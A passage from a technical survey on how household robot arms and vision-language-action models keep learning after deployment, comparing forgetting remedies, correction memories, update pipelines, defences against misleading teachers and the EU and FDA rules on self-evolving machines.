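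The model had kept its old responses to the stored frames but not to others. On unstored frames from the same demonstrations, its predicted movements changed 22 and 68 times as much as on the stored ones. Replaying the stored frames more often cannot directly correct the model's responses to frames outside the store.

Chen and colleagues' remedy, cross-instruction anchoring (XIA), works as follows:

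1. Before the new task, keep a frozen copy of the policy.
2. Pair camera images from the new task with old instructions, such as "put the bowl on the stove".
3. Ask the frozen copy what it would do in each case.
4. Train the new policy to give the same answers, while it also learns the new task and replays the stored frames.

This method needs no additional old recordings. In simulation and on a real robot, it led to more success and less forgetting than replay alone. But it preserves whatever the old policy would have done, including its mistakes.

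### Penalising changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) stores the old weights instead of old data. It minimises

loss = (loss on the new data) + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value after the old tasks, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ measures how much the weight matters to the old tasks. Hu and colleagues estimate it as the average of the squared gradient, which is large if small changes to the weight have a large effect.

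In the example with cups and plates, a and b matter equally for cups, so suppose both have F = 1. With λ = 2 and a squared error for plates, training minimises (b + 1)² + (a − 1)² + (b − 1)². The result is a = 1 and b = 0. Cups now move left at 1 cm/s instead of 2, and plates don't move. Both velocities are off by 1 cm/s, although a = 3 and b = −1 would have been right for both tasks.

EWC misses that solution because it penalises each weight separately. For cups, only the sum a + b matters, so raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount does no harm. A full table of interactions between weights would capture this, but it would need about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion weights.

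EWC did little to help VLAs keep old skills. In Liu, Kim and colleagues' tests, it reduced π0's forgetting from 69.6 to 60.8 points on one set of tasks and from 56.2 to 54.3 on another, and made no clear difference for GR00T. In Hu and colleagues' reinforcement learning tests, there was hardly any forgetting to prevent, and EWC mainly held back new learning. Final success on LIBERO-Spatial was 66% with EWC and 81% without it.

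Conservative supervised fine-tuning (ConSFT), from Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Foundational Capabilities in Flow-Matching VLAs through Conservative SFT*, limits change in a different way. It stores neither old data nor old weights. It multiplies the loss on each new example by

exp(−loss / τ),

and treats this factor as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. Examples that the model predicts badly would normally cause the largest changes, so ConSFT gives them the least weight. With τ = 1, an example with a loss of 0.1 keeps 90% of its influence and one with a loss of 2 keeps 14%. During training τ changes so that the method gradually turns into ordinary imitation, and the hard examples count more.

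The researchers trained π0 on one LIBERO task where it performed poorly, then tested it on two other sets of tasks. They also tried PPO, a reinforcement learning method that normally limits ("clips") how far each update can move the policy.

| Method | New task | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 49% |
| Ordinary imitation | 90% | 9% |
| Replay | 90% | 18% |
| LoRA | 90% | 24% |
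| ConSFT | 90% | 34% |
| PPO with clipping | 95% | 39% |
| PPO without clipping | 87% | 3% |

According to the paper's summary, ConSFT keeps old abilities better than ordinary imitation by an average of over 20 points. But the average advantage is about 16 points across the paper's five main comparisons, which cover three models and two benchmarks.

On a real robot, ConSFT's advantage was about 20 points. The robot's π0.5 model could already sort objects, and it then learned to move tall test tubes between racks. After ordinary imitation, it still found the old objects but closed its gripper too high above them, as if they were test tubes. ConSFT largely prevented this error.

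Replay does much worse in this table than in the other studies. The studies tested whether models retained different kinds of skills. Zhu and colleagues tested their robot on the same tasks whose demonstrations it had replayed, while Zhang, Zhai and colleagues trained π0 on a single task and then tested general abilities it had before that training. Developers outside the company that built a model often cannot access its pretraining data, so they may have little suitable data to replay.

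The two PPO results also complicate Hu and colleagues' explanation. PPO without clipping learns from the policy's own attempts but kept only 3%, which suggests that such learning is not enough to protect a policy. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues attribute the protection to the limit on each update. The two explanations may be compatible, because GRPO, the method Hu and colleagues used, normally includes a similar limit.

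ConSFT learns unfamiliar movements slowly, as the researchers acknowledge, which is a drawback in a household. If a resident with an injured arm starts guiding the robot in short, low strokes, her demonstrations will have a high loss, and the method will nearly ignore them at first.

### Adding parameters for each task

A robot can't overwrite an old skill if the weights that hold it never change, so one approach keeps the original model fixed and trains a separate module for each task. LoRA, a common way to build these modules, replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA and trains only B and A, which are much smaller matrices. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, a rank-32 LoRA trains 256,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

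Hu and colleagues tested one version of this approach, dynamic weight expansion. It prevented all forgetting, as its design guarantees, and reached 80%, 92% and 88% success on three sets of tasks, one or two percentage points below a single LoRA trained on each task in turn. Training one module couldn't improve another, and the separate modules didn't improve success on tasks the robot hadn't practised, whereas the single LoRA raised it by 3 to 6 points.

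Sharing one LoRA caused almost no loss with reinforcement learning, but a loss of 78.7 points with imitation learning. A resident who guides the arm is teaching it by imitation, so separate modules are safer for her lessons.

The arm then has to choose the right module, which is easy if the resident says "hang up the cup" and harder if she says "tidy up". If it chooses the wrong one, it seems to her to have forgotten the skill, even though the skill is intact. But the arm can delete a module if a lesson turns out to be a mistake. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that improve after deployment, reports a general move towards small, reversible additions.

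### Fixed weights and a memory of corrections

Much of what people in a household teach a robot arm is where things belong, which requires no new movements. The arm can store these lessons outside its neural network without changing any weights, but it must then determine which later situations each lesson applies to.

*CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the reach of a correction. In its example, a robot sets a glass of water beside a laptop, near the edge of the table, and the person says, "Not there." She may want drinks kept away from the laptop or away from the edge. If someone then moves the laptop to the middle of the table, the glass can go in the original spot under the first rule but not under the second.

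CRAFT keeps the robot's skills fixed and learns only which actions people accept. Its decision method, the scope ladder, works like this:

1. If the robot has already had a verdict on the same action in a nearly identical scene, it follows its memory.
2. Otherwise it combines three predictions: one from similar remembered scenes, one from about 1,800 possible rules, and one from a simple statistical model for requirements that the rules can't express. Each prediction counts more if it has matched earlier verdicts.
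3. If the best action has a probability between 25% and 75% of being acceptable, the robot asks, provided it has questions left. Otherwise it acts if the probability is at least 50% and holds off if it is lower.

Suppose the laptop rule and the edge rule are the only possible rules and start out equally likely. The first "Not there" fits both, so each stays at 50%. When the laptop moves, the original spot has a 50% chance of being acceptable, and the robot asks about it. If the person says the spot is fine, the probability of the laptop rule rises to 95%, because CRAFT allows for a 5% chance that a verdict doesn't match the true rule.

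CRAFT also records physical success separately from acceptance, so if the robot drops the glass on the way, it learns nothing about where the glass belongs. A robot that recorded both kinds of failure together might conclude that the destination was wrong.

The researchers tested the ladder at 150 simulated sites. Each acceptable action earned 1 point, each unacceptable one lost 1, and holding off scored 0. In new situations the ladder averaged 0.56 per job, compared with 0.49 for a memory of similar cases. In a test where about 62% of jobs repeated a situation, the ladder scored 0.65 and the memory 0.60. A robot that knew the true rule would have scored about 0.86. When both methods could ask questions, the ladder also asked fewer.

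The advantage disappeared when the rule changed without warning and situations recurred. After the change, the ladder scored 0.30 and the memory 0.32, because both kept using verdicts from before the change. Deleting old approvals that conflicted with a new rejection closed only about 5% of the gap to a robot given the new rule.

A smaller test with a simulated robot compared the ladder with a language model that kept past examples and editable notes. The ladder completed 96 of 120 jobs acceptably and the language model 94, but in the 30 jobs after a rule change, the ladder attempted nine wrong actions and the language model four. An adapted version of CarryOn, the system with revisable user preferences, also did better than the ladder after changes, completing 22 of 30 jobs acceptably against the ladder's 17. The evidence for these differences is tentative because the test covered only six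 sequences of jobs per comparison. All the feedback in these tests was simulated and correct.

A memory can also hold lessons about how to move. In *Learning from Physical Experience*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra control of a real two-armed robot and added a system called LEXP. A planner divides the task into steps. After each action, a second module compares what the robot tried with what the cameras show, writes down useful lessons, and advises the model on its next action. Each lesson includes when it applies, the evidence for it and its limits. If a lesson conflicts with what the cameras show, the cameras take precedence.

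In one case, the robot moving bread with tongs couldn't see their tips. In the first attempt, it took 333 seconds to start turning the tongs so that the camera could see the tips. It stored the idea of checking them, and in the next two attempts it moved its free wrist camera into position after 88 and 83 seconds.

Across 12 tasks with three trials each, Astra succeeded in 2 of 36 trials without any memory, 19 with a record of its recent actions, and 23 with LEXP. Most of the gain therefore came from remembering recent actions, and the four additional successes with LEXP could easily be due to chance. In a separate comparison on three tasks, LEXP succeeded in 7 of 9 trials, but in only 3 without its stored lessons and 4 without the planner. These results also suggest that LEXP helps, but the numbers are again small.

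Stored advice doesn't help when the model can't carry out the movement a task requires. The robot failed every trial of folding a towel and sweeping, with or without LEXP. The benefit also depends on the model. On three tasks with small objects, a record of past actions raised Astra from 0 to 8 successes in 9 trials and Claude Opus 5.5 from 0 to 4, while Sol 5.6 fell from 1 to 0.

### Unmarked changes and wrong labels

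Most of these experiments mark where one task ends and the next begins, and nearly all their demonstrations are correct. A robot in a kitchen can't count on either marked tasks or correct demonstrations. EWC has to know when to record the important weights, and XIA has to know when to copy the old policy. If a resident's movements change gradually as her arm heals, there is no clear point at which to do either. The robot could save a copy of its policy every night, but some copies would preserve half-learned behavior.

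A robot could use a detector to determine when to update. In *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, Yoon and Seo (2026) train a simulated robot on its own recent experience only when it detects a distribution shift, since constant updates can make a policy worse in general. Their method handles only covariate shift, so it could react to new lighting but not to a resident who now wants the same cups in a different cupboard. For that, the arm would need to compare its predictions with her actions, as ConformalDAgger does.

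Replay causes trouble when the stored data is wrong. If the arm stores a picture of a mug mislabelled "bowl", it trains on that mistake in every later round. Correct data can also go out of date. Suppose the resident moves the mugs from the left-hand cupboard to the right-hand one. If 50 of every 100 training demonstrations are new and show mugs going right, and 10 of the 50 replayed ones still show mugs going left, then one in six mug demonstrations teaches the arm the wrong cupboard. The arm should drop the old demonstrations, but only once it has established that the new ones replace them and aren't an exception for one evening.

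Backward transfer can't show whether the arm handled this change well. If the arm put 90% of mugs in the left-hand cupboard before the change and none afterwards, a test that still counts the left-hand cupboard as correct gives −0.9, the same score as if the arm had forgotten where mugs go. An arm that ignored the resident would score 0, which indicates no forgetting. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a robot in a changing environment has to forget some things, and note that the field has no standard test for learning under continuous change. They propose measuring how fast a robot adapts, how much it forgets, how badly it performs during the transition, and whether it loses any safety-related abilities.

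### When two residents disagree

Even an arm that forgets nothing can't satisfy two people who want opposite things. Suppose one resident teaches it to put the blue mug in the left cupboard and another teaches it to use the right one, with equally many demonstrations. If the scene and instruction are the same, the training data contains two contradictory answers. Averaging them would match neither, and a policy that reproduces the range of demonstrations will choose each cupboard half the time. Replaying old demonstrations during later training would keep both answers in the data.

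The arm can do better if it knows who is asking. It could keep a separate module or set of rules for each resident and use the one that matches the person giving the instruction. This works well for how fast the arm moves or how close it comes to a person. It works less well for where to put the mug, because both residents need to find it and it can only be in one cupboard at a time.

Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* that most work on adapting robots to people assumes a single user. They represent each person's preferences as arguments that support or attack one another, and recalculate the strength of each argument as the robot observes more. In their case study, a robot mediates between a caregiver and the person receiving care during a frailty assessment.

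Such a method needs a starting strength for each argument, and somebody has to decide how much each person's wishes count. The number of demonstrations is a poor guide because it would favour whoever has the most time to teach the arm. For the mug, the arm could tell both residents that their instructions conflict and keep using the current cupboard until they agree.

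## Updating robots that are already in use

A manufacturer that wants its kitchen robot arms to keep learning has to decide which recordings to train on, when to retrain, and how to check a new policy before the arms use it. A poor decision can cause the arms in every kitchen to repeat one resident's mistake.

### From an intervention to a new policy

An early system of this kind is Sirius, which Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, designed so that a robot arm could work and learn at the same time. One round goes like this:

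1. The robot works with its current policy while a person watches. The first policy comes from a small number of demonstrations.
2. If the person expects a failure, she takes over with a handheld controller until the difficult part is over.
3. The system records every action as a demonstration, an intervention, an ordinary robot action, or a robot action just before an intervention.
4. It gives each class a weight and trains a new policy on all the data so far.
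5. The robot starts using the new policy, and the next round begins.

Each class's weight is the share it should have in training divided by its share of the recordings. Interventions should make up 50% of training, because they show how to handle situations where the robot was about to fail. The 15 actions before each intervention get a weight of zero, because the person's decision to step in suggests that those actions were bad. Fifteen actions take about two seconds, which was the operator's average reaction time. Demonstrations keep the share they have in the recordings, and ordinary robot actions make up the rest.

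Suppose 1,000 recorded actions include 200 from demonstrations, 100 from interventions, 50 from just before interventions and 650 ordinary robot actions. Each intervention action gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, and each ordinary robot action gets 0.3 / 0.65 = 0.46. An intervention action therefore counts about 11 times as much as an ordinary one.

The researchers ran three rounds on two simulated tasks and two real ones (inserting gears and packing coffee pods). Without human help, the final policies beat the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on the real robot. The share of time under human control fell from round to round.

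Sirius can also work with limited storage. In one simulated task, it kept only 500 of more than 3,000 recordings and did at least as well as when it kept them all, as long as it deleted the recordings with the fewest interventions first. Deleting the oldest or newest first worked less well. But each task had a single operator, whose wishes stayed the same. In a household, the recordings with the most interventions might come from a resident who has since moved out, so the age of a recording would matter more.

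### Knowing when to call a person

Sirius requires someone to watch the robot all the time. *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2023) adds a monitor that calls a person when it predicts trouble. The monitor simulates 200 versions of the next ten steps and measures how far the predicted situations are from the nearest demonstrations. If they are close, a classifier estimates whether they resemble the moments just before people stepped in. The monitor calls for help if five of the last ten situations looked like failures.

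The classifier learns from interventions, so it can get training examples without the robot failing. However, the first round still needs constant supervision. The table shows success rates in the third round, when a person helped on request. ThriftyDAgger is an earlier method that asks for help in situations that look unfamiliar or risky.

| Task | With the monitor | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|
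| Nut assembly (simulated) | 100% | 88.1% |
| Threading (simulated) | 98.7% | 77.5% |
| Packing coffee pods (real) | 92.5% | 57.5% |
| Gear assembly (real) | 82.9% | 70.0% |

These rates include the person's help, so they measure how well the person and the policy perform together, not the policy alone. In a separate test, the monitor and a person agreed on only a fifth to a third of the moments that either marked as risky.

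Only one person supervised each task, so the monitor learned that person's judgment of what is dangerous. The monitor may also need retraining after the robot is updated, because people tend to correct a robot sooner when it has a good record.

### Learning from the robot's own attempts

Most of what a robot records is its own behaviour, which includes mistakes and slow successes that it shouldn't copy. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, developed a method called RECAP to learn from this mixture. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, used it to train a VLA:

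1. The robot attempts a task, and people record whether it succeeded. An operator may correct it along the way.
2. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until success.
3. For each action, RECAP calculates an advantage: the steps predicted before it, minus the steps taken since, minus the steps predicted afterwards.
4. The policy trains on all the data, with a label that marks each action as good or bad according to its advantage. When the robot works, the policy always receives the "good" label as part of its input.

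Suppose the value function predicts that 200 steps remain, and 50 steps later it predicts 120. The advantage is 200 − 50 − 120 = 30, so the robot is 30 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the robot fumbles and the second prediction is 170 instead, the advantage is −20. The researchers generally set the advantage threshold so that about 40% of the new data counted as good.

RECAP labels every human correction as good, regardless of its advantage. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always correct well, but they also write that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. The assumption would be even weaker if the corrections came from tired residents.

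The robot made espresso, folded laundry and assembled cardboard boxes. Learning from its own attempts more than doubled its successes per hour for espresso and mixed laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Its success rate reached about 90% or higher on every task except mixed laundry. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

These gains took a lot of practice. For T-shirts and shorts, the researchers collected 300 attempts in each of two rounds, without human corrections. For boxes, each round had 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with an operator ready to step in. At the ten-minute limit per attempt, a round of box attempts would have taken 160 hours of robot time. The number of boxes per hour fell after the first round and doubled only after the second. A company that released every new version without testing it would therefore have shipped a slower robot after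 the first round. To avoid drift, the researchers started each round of training from the original pretrained model instead of the latest version.

In *HELP*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce human labour by having two people supervise 12 robots. A floor operator walks among the robots, resets their scenes and presses a key when a robot is about to fail. A teleoperator with a virtual-reality headset then controls that robot remotely. Training a skilled teleoperator can take weeks or months, so this person does only teleoperation. Each key press also becomes a training example for a model that predicts when a robot needs help.

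HELP cuts recordings into pieces instead of labelling every action as good or bad. A model sorts the pieces into progress, idling, errors and recovery, and the policy trains only on progress and recovery. If a recording shows an arm dropping a cup, pausing, picking it up and putting it away, a policy trained on the whole recording might learn to drop cups before picking them up. With HELP, the policy learns only from the pick-up and the delivery.

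The next table shows how many recoveries people demonstrated for each task and how the success rate changed. The stirrer task had one round of training and the others had two. The fourth column shows the results when the final round left out the robot's own recordings.

| Task | Human recoveries | Before | Final round with human recoveries only | Full HELP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a beaker in a refrigerator | 443 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
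| Load a microplate reader | 302 | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Move four test tubes | 652 | 35% | 70% | 95% |
| Place a beaker on a stirrer | 230 | 55% | 70% | 90% |

The robot's own recordings helped, but this comparison can't show whether cutting them mattered, because the version in the fourth column had less data. Training on the same recordings without cuts would have tested this. The cutting model also makes mistakes. Its F1 score for failed or unfinished endings, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms, was 61% on held-out recordings.

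### Updating the robot within an hour

Systems that update robots already in use collect a batch of data before the robot gets a new policy. *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presented TIDE, which retrains the policy while the robot works and installs a new version after every five successful episodes. The operator confirms each success, and TIDE discards all other episodes. It labels each stretch of 50 actions as human or robot and drops stretches that contain both. While the robot works, the policy always runs with the "human" label.

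The researchers tested TIDE on a two-armed robot that inserted screwdriver bits, folded and hung towels, and packed a chain. Each task took less than an hour, including training on eight high-end processors. The bit task needed 41 successful episodes, with 21.6 minutes of recorded movement. The operator controlled the robot for 3.7% of that time, or about 48 seconds, but still had to watch it and reset the scene throughout.

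The researchers compared TIDE with collecting all the data before training, using the same number of training steps. Over 20 trials per task, both methods completed the same number of bit insertions, while TIDE completed one more trial on each towel task and two more on the chain. Such small differences could easily be due to chance, so the main benefit was speed. The labels seemed to help more. On the bit task, the robot achieved 80% of the milestones with labels and 65% without, though this too was a single comparison with 20 trials each.

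TIDE includes no separate test before a new version replaces the old one, so it relies on the operator to catch a bad update. Gu and colleagues also didn't test how well the robot retained what it learned. They warn that keeping only successful episodes may bias the data. For example, an arm that always fails with heavy pans would get no training on them unless the operator stepped in to make those episodes succeed.

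### Using corrections as hints

A correction can rescue one attempt without being the best movement to copy. In *When, Where, and What to Correct*, Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026) leave the robot's original policy unchanged and add a small adjustment to it:

motion = original motion + g · adjustment,

where g is 1 when the robot needs the adjustment and 0 otherwise. Their method, ARC (adaptive residual correction), uses human corrections in two ways:

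- **When to adjust.** A classifier learns to recognise the five recorded states before each correction. When the researchers trained it on states during corrections instead, it never activated in ten unassisted attempts, because the person's help had already changed those states.
- **Where to adjust.** ARC finds the combinations of joint movements that people used most. Two or three combinations accounted for at least 96% of the corrections' squared size, although the arm has seven joints.

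The robot then practises adjustments within those limits and uses reinforcement learning to keep the ones that succeed. For example, if a resident always corrects how the arm handles a cup by moving its shoulder and wrist together, the arm would practise that combined movement and not adjust its other joints.

The researchers collected 8 to 10 attempts with corrections per task, then ran two rounds of practice without a person. Afterward, they tested each version of the robot 12 times per task.

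| Task | Original policy | Copying the corrections | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking trays | 7 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Inserting a marker | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Stacking cups | 2 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

ARC raised overall success from 33% to 75%, while a version that copied the corrections succeeded 31% of the time. The comparison favours ARC somewhat, because ARC had extra practice and the copying version could move all seven joints freely. On the marker task, the classifier recognised only 17 of 36 corrections that the researchers had kept out of training. Singh and colleagues note that the classifier may depend on who made the corrections.

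ARC is easy to undo, since setting g to 0 restores the original policy exactly. But it needs a measure of success. If a resident pushes a cup lower because she prefers it there, but the arm is rewarded for delivering the cup at any height, the arm won't learn her preference through practice.

### Which flagged inputs should enter training

Most of these systems filter the robot's behaviour much more strictly than the person's. Sirius gives interventions extra weight, RECAP marks them all as good, HELP trains on the recoveries that people demonstrate, and TIDE accepts them if the operator says the episode succeeded. This makes sense with trained operators, but a household detector will flag human input that might be a new preference or a mistake. If the arm leaves all flagged input out of its training, it can't adapt to people who have changed, but if it trains on all of it, it learns their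 mistakes.

The arm can store flagged inputs separately until it has more evidence. Each entry should record the scene, the person, the detector's score and the version of the policy in use. The policy version matters because the person may have pushed the arm in response to a fault that a later update fixed.

Suppose the store holds 100 flagged pushes, of which 40 express new wishes and 60 are slips. A wish has an 80% chance of coming up again in the same form, and a slip has a 5% chance. When the arm asks about a push, the resident gives the right answer 95% of the time. The expected results, rounded to whole numbers, are:

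| Rule | Wishes learned | Slips learned | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out all flagged pushes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Train on all of them | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Wait for one repetition | 32 | 3 | 0 |
| Ask about each one | 38 | 3 | 100 |
| Wait for one repetition, then ask | 30 | 0 | 35 |

Waiting fails if the same cause, such as a tremor, keeps producing the same error. It is also slow. If guests visit twice a year, the arm might wait six months to learn where their glasses go. Asking is faster but can annoy people, and a resident may say yes without listening. The last rule seems the best default for a household, although it would miss 10 of the 40 wishes in this example.

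The rule should also depend on how serious a mistake would be. The arm could learn a new cupboard for mugs after one confirmation, because a resident can easily move a mug back. A request to move faster near people should need much stronger evidence. A push that keeps the arm away from someone's face should take effect immediately, even if the arm does not later train on it.

Keeping a change local to one user limits the harm if the change is wrong, though it doesn't make the change more likely to be right. If the arm stores a wrong lesson in one resident's module, the error affects only her and she can delete it, whereas adding the lesson to a policy that 10,000 kitchens share would affect all of them. But keeping changes local means every household has to teach its arm the same things. A manufacturer could reduce this repetition by adding a lesson to the shared policy once many households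 have taught it independently, but it would still have to keep differences in taste local.

### Careless and misleading teachers

A careless teacher may give poor corrections without meaning to. ARC can guard against this because it evaluates an adjustment by its result instead of copying the person. RECAP could also score human corrections with its value function, but Amin and colleagues found it useful to mark them all as good, probably because their operators were skilled. Two other methods address imperfect corrections more directly. SiLRI, cited by Singh and colleagues, balances imitation and reinforcement learning when interventions may be poor. ROVE, cited by Zhai and colleagues, looks for the most valuable behaviour within recordings of mixed quality.

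Defences based on results don't help with matters of taste, and the RIME filter described earlier is unreliable when wrong answers follow a pattern.

A deliberately misleading teacher is harder to stop because the false lessons can be consistent. A visitor could get past a rule that waits for repetition by repeatedly teaching the arm to leave glasses at the edge of the counter. Someone with many false accounts could send bad corrections to the manufacturer. None of the experiments with Sirius, RECAP, HELP, TIDE or ARC included a teacher who tried to mislead the robot, so it is unknown how well these systems would resist one.

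As general precautions, the arm can accept lasting changes only from people it recognises as residents, and the manufacturer can limit how much any one household affects the shared policy. The manufacturer can also combine households' answers using a method that resists extreme values, such as the median. Suppose nine households teach their arms to hand over cups at 20 cm/s and a tenth teaches 200 cm/s. The average is 38 cm/s, but the median is still 20 cm/s. The median gives no protection if most of the accounts are false.

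A robot can also learn a bad lesson that applies only in a rare situation, such as dropping whatever is in the gripper when a red mug is on the table. A test would reveal this only if it included a red mug. The manufacturer should therefore record which data went into each version of the learned policy, to be able to remove bad data and retrain. Limits on speed and force should be kept outside the policy, where the people teaching the robot can't change them.

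### Continuous learning or tested releases

Even if all the data is good, the manufacturer has to decide how often to update the policy. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that deployed reinforcement learning systems should never stop learning if they can't reach a perfect policy but still receive a measure of their performance. They give four reasons why a fixed policy goes out of date: the system's own actions change its surroundings, the surroundings change for other reasons, people's goals change, and situations come up that training didn't cover. Even a robot arm that repeats one movement needs further learning, because its joints wear out and its accuracy drifts. With periodic retraining, performance declines until someone notices, recovers after the update and then declines again.

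Their main examples are software. Lyft, a ride-hailing company, matched drivers with passengers using a continuously learning system, which brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests code, handles over 400 million requests a day. Releasing a new version and collecting data for the next takes 1.5 to 2 hours. A new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. A household robot gets far less feedback, and its mistakes can injure someone. Cursor also updates its tool through frequent releases, so its results are evidence for short update cycles at least as much as for learning without a break.

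Behdin and colleagues also discuss the case for fixed policies. Developers can test a fixed policy thoroughly, list its faults and measure its limits before anyone depends on it. Periodic retraining is also a form of adaptation. They reply that a fixed policy can become unsafe as the world changes, and that people may not choose the best time to retrain it. But they limit their argument to systems that get reliable feedback. They acknowledge that a robot vacuum cleaner gets only sporadic feedback in a home, and that a failing sensor can corrupt what a system learns. Both problems also apply to a robot arm in a kitchen.

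Periodic releases also leave time for safety tests, which need many trials. To show with 95% confidence that a policy fails in fewer than 1% of trials, a developer needs about 300 trials in a row without a failure. An arm that moves 20 cups a day would take 15 days to complete them. A manufacturer with 12 test robots could finish in 25 minutes if each trial took a minute. It could run this test before every monthly release, but a system that updates after every five episodes replaces each version before it can collect enough evidence about it.

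Updates can be tested faster in simulation. Nguyen and colleagues report that developers are gradually shifting the checking of updates from people to world models, which predict the results of a robot's actions. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that a policy may exploit errors in such a model and appear better than it is, and that world models can't replace measurements on a real robot or independent safety mechanisms. It also recommends reporting how often people had to intervene and how many safety incidents occurred, along with success rates and completion times.

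An update can make a robot more dangerous even if its average success rate rises. For example, an arm's success at moving cups might rise from 90% to 95%, but the arm might no longer stop for a hand. Nguyen and colleagues found that existing systems don't explicitly prevent updates from removing safety-critical abilities. Manufacturers should therefore repeat every earlier safety check before releasing an update, and withhold the update if any check fails.

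For a household arm, the stronger case is for combining immediate learning with tested updates. The arm can learn immediately where a resident keeps her mugs, because it can store that in a memory that is easy to correct. But the shared policy that controls its movements should change only in tested releases. Behdin and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback policy for systems that keep learning, which would also be useful here. If residents start to intervene twice as often after an update, the arm could return to the previous version while the manufacturer investigates.

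### What regulators require

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. It includes rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning roughly that their behaviour can change through learning. The manufacturer's risk assessment has to cover hazards that it can foresee from the intended changes in behaviour after sale. For machines that also work with some autonomy, there are three further requirements:

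- The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- Software that performs a safety function must allow the recording of data about its safety-related decisions, and this data must remain available for a year.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

An independent body must assess any safety component or built-in safety system that uses machine learning and has self-evolving behaviour. This requirement probably doesn't apply if a kitchen arm learns only where cups belong and a separate, fixed system stops it near a person's hand. That gives manufacturers a practical reason to keep safety functions out of the learned policy. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", which leaves some doubt about whether the requirement covers networks that stop learning before sale. The regulation also excludes many household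 appliances that fall under other EU rules, so whether it applies to a kitchen arm could depend as much on the arm's legal category as on how it learns.

Updates can also change who is responsible for a robot. A change may legally count as a substantial modification if the manufacturer didn't plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require new protective measures. A company that makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine.

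In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to medical devices in advance. Congress gave this system a legal basis in December 2022. In December 2024, the FDA published final guidance for devices that use AI, which it reissued in August 2025. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan that describes the planned changes, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. A significant change outside the plan still needs a new application.

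The guidance allows both automatic and manual updates, to individual devices or to all of them. A robot arm or prosthesis for a disabled user can be a medical device, though an ordinary kitchen arm isn't. The maker of a prosthesis that requires FDA authorisation could, for example, propose to retrain its gesture classifier on each user's muscle signals. The plan would state how much data the retraining needs, how accurately the new classifier must recognise the existing gestures, and when the device must go back to the old classifier.
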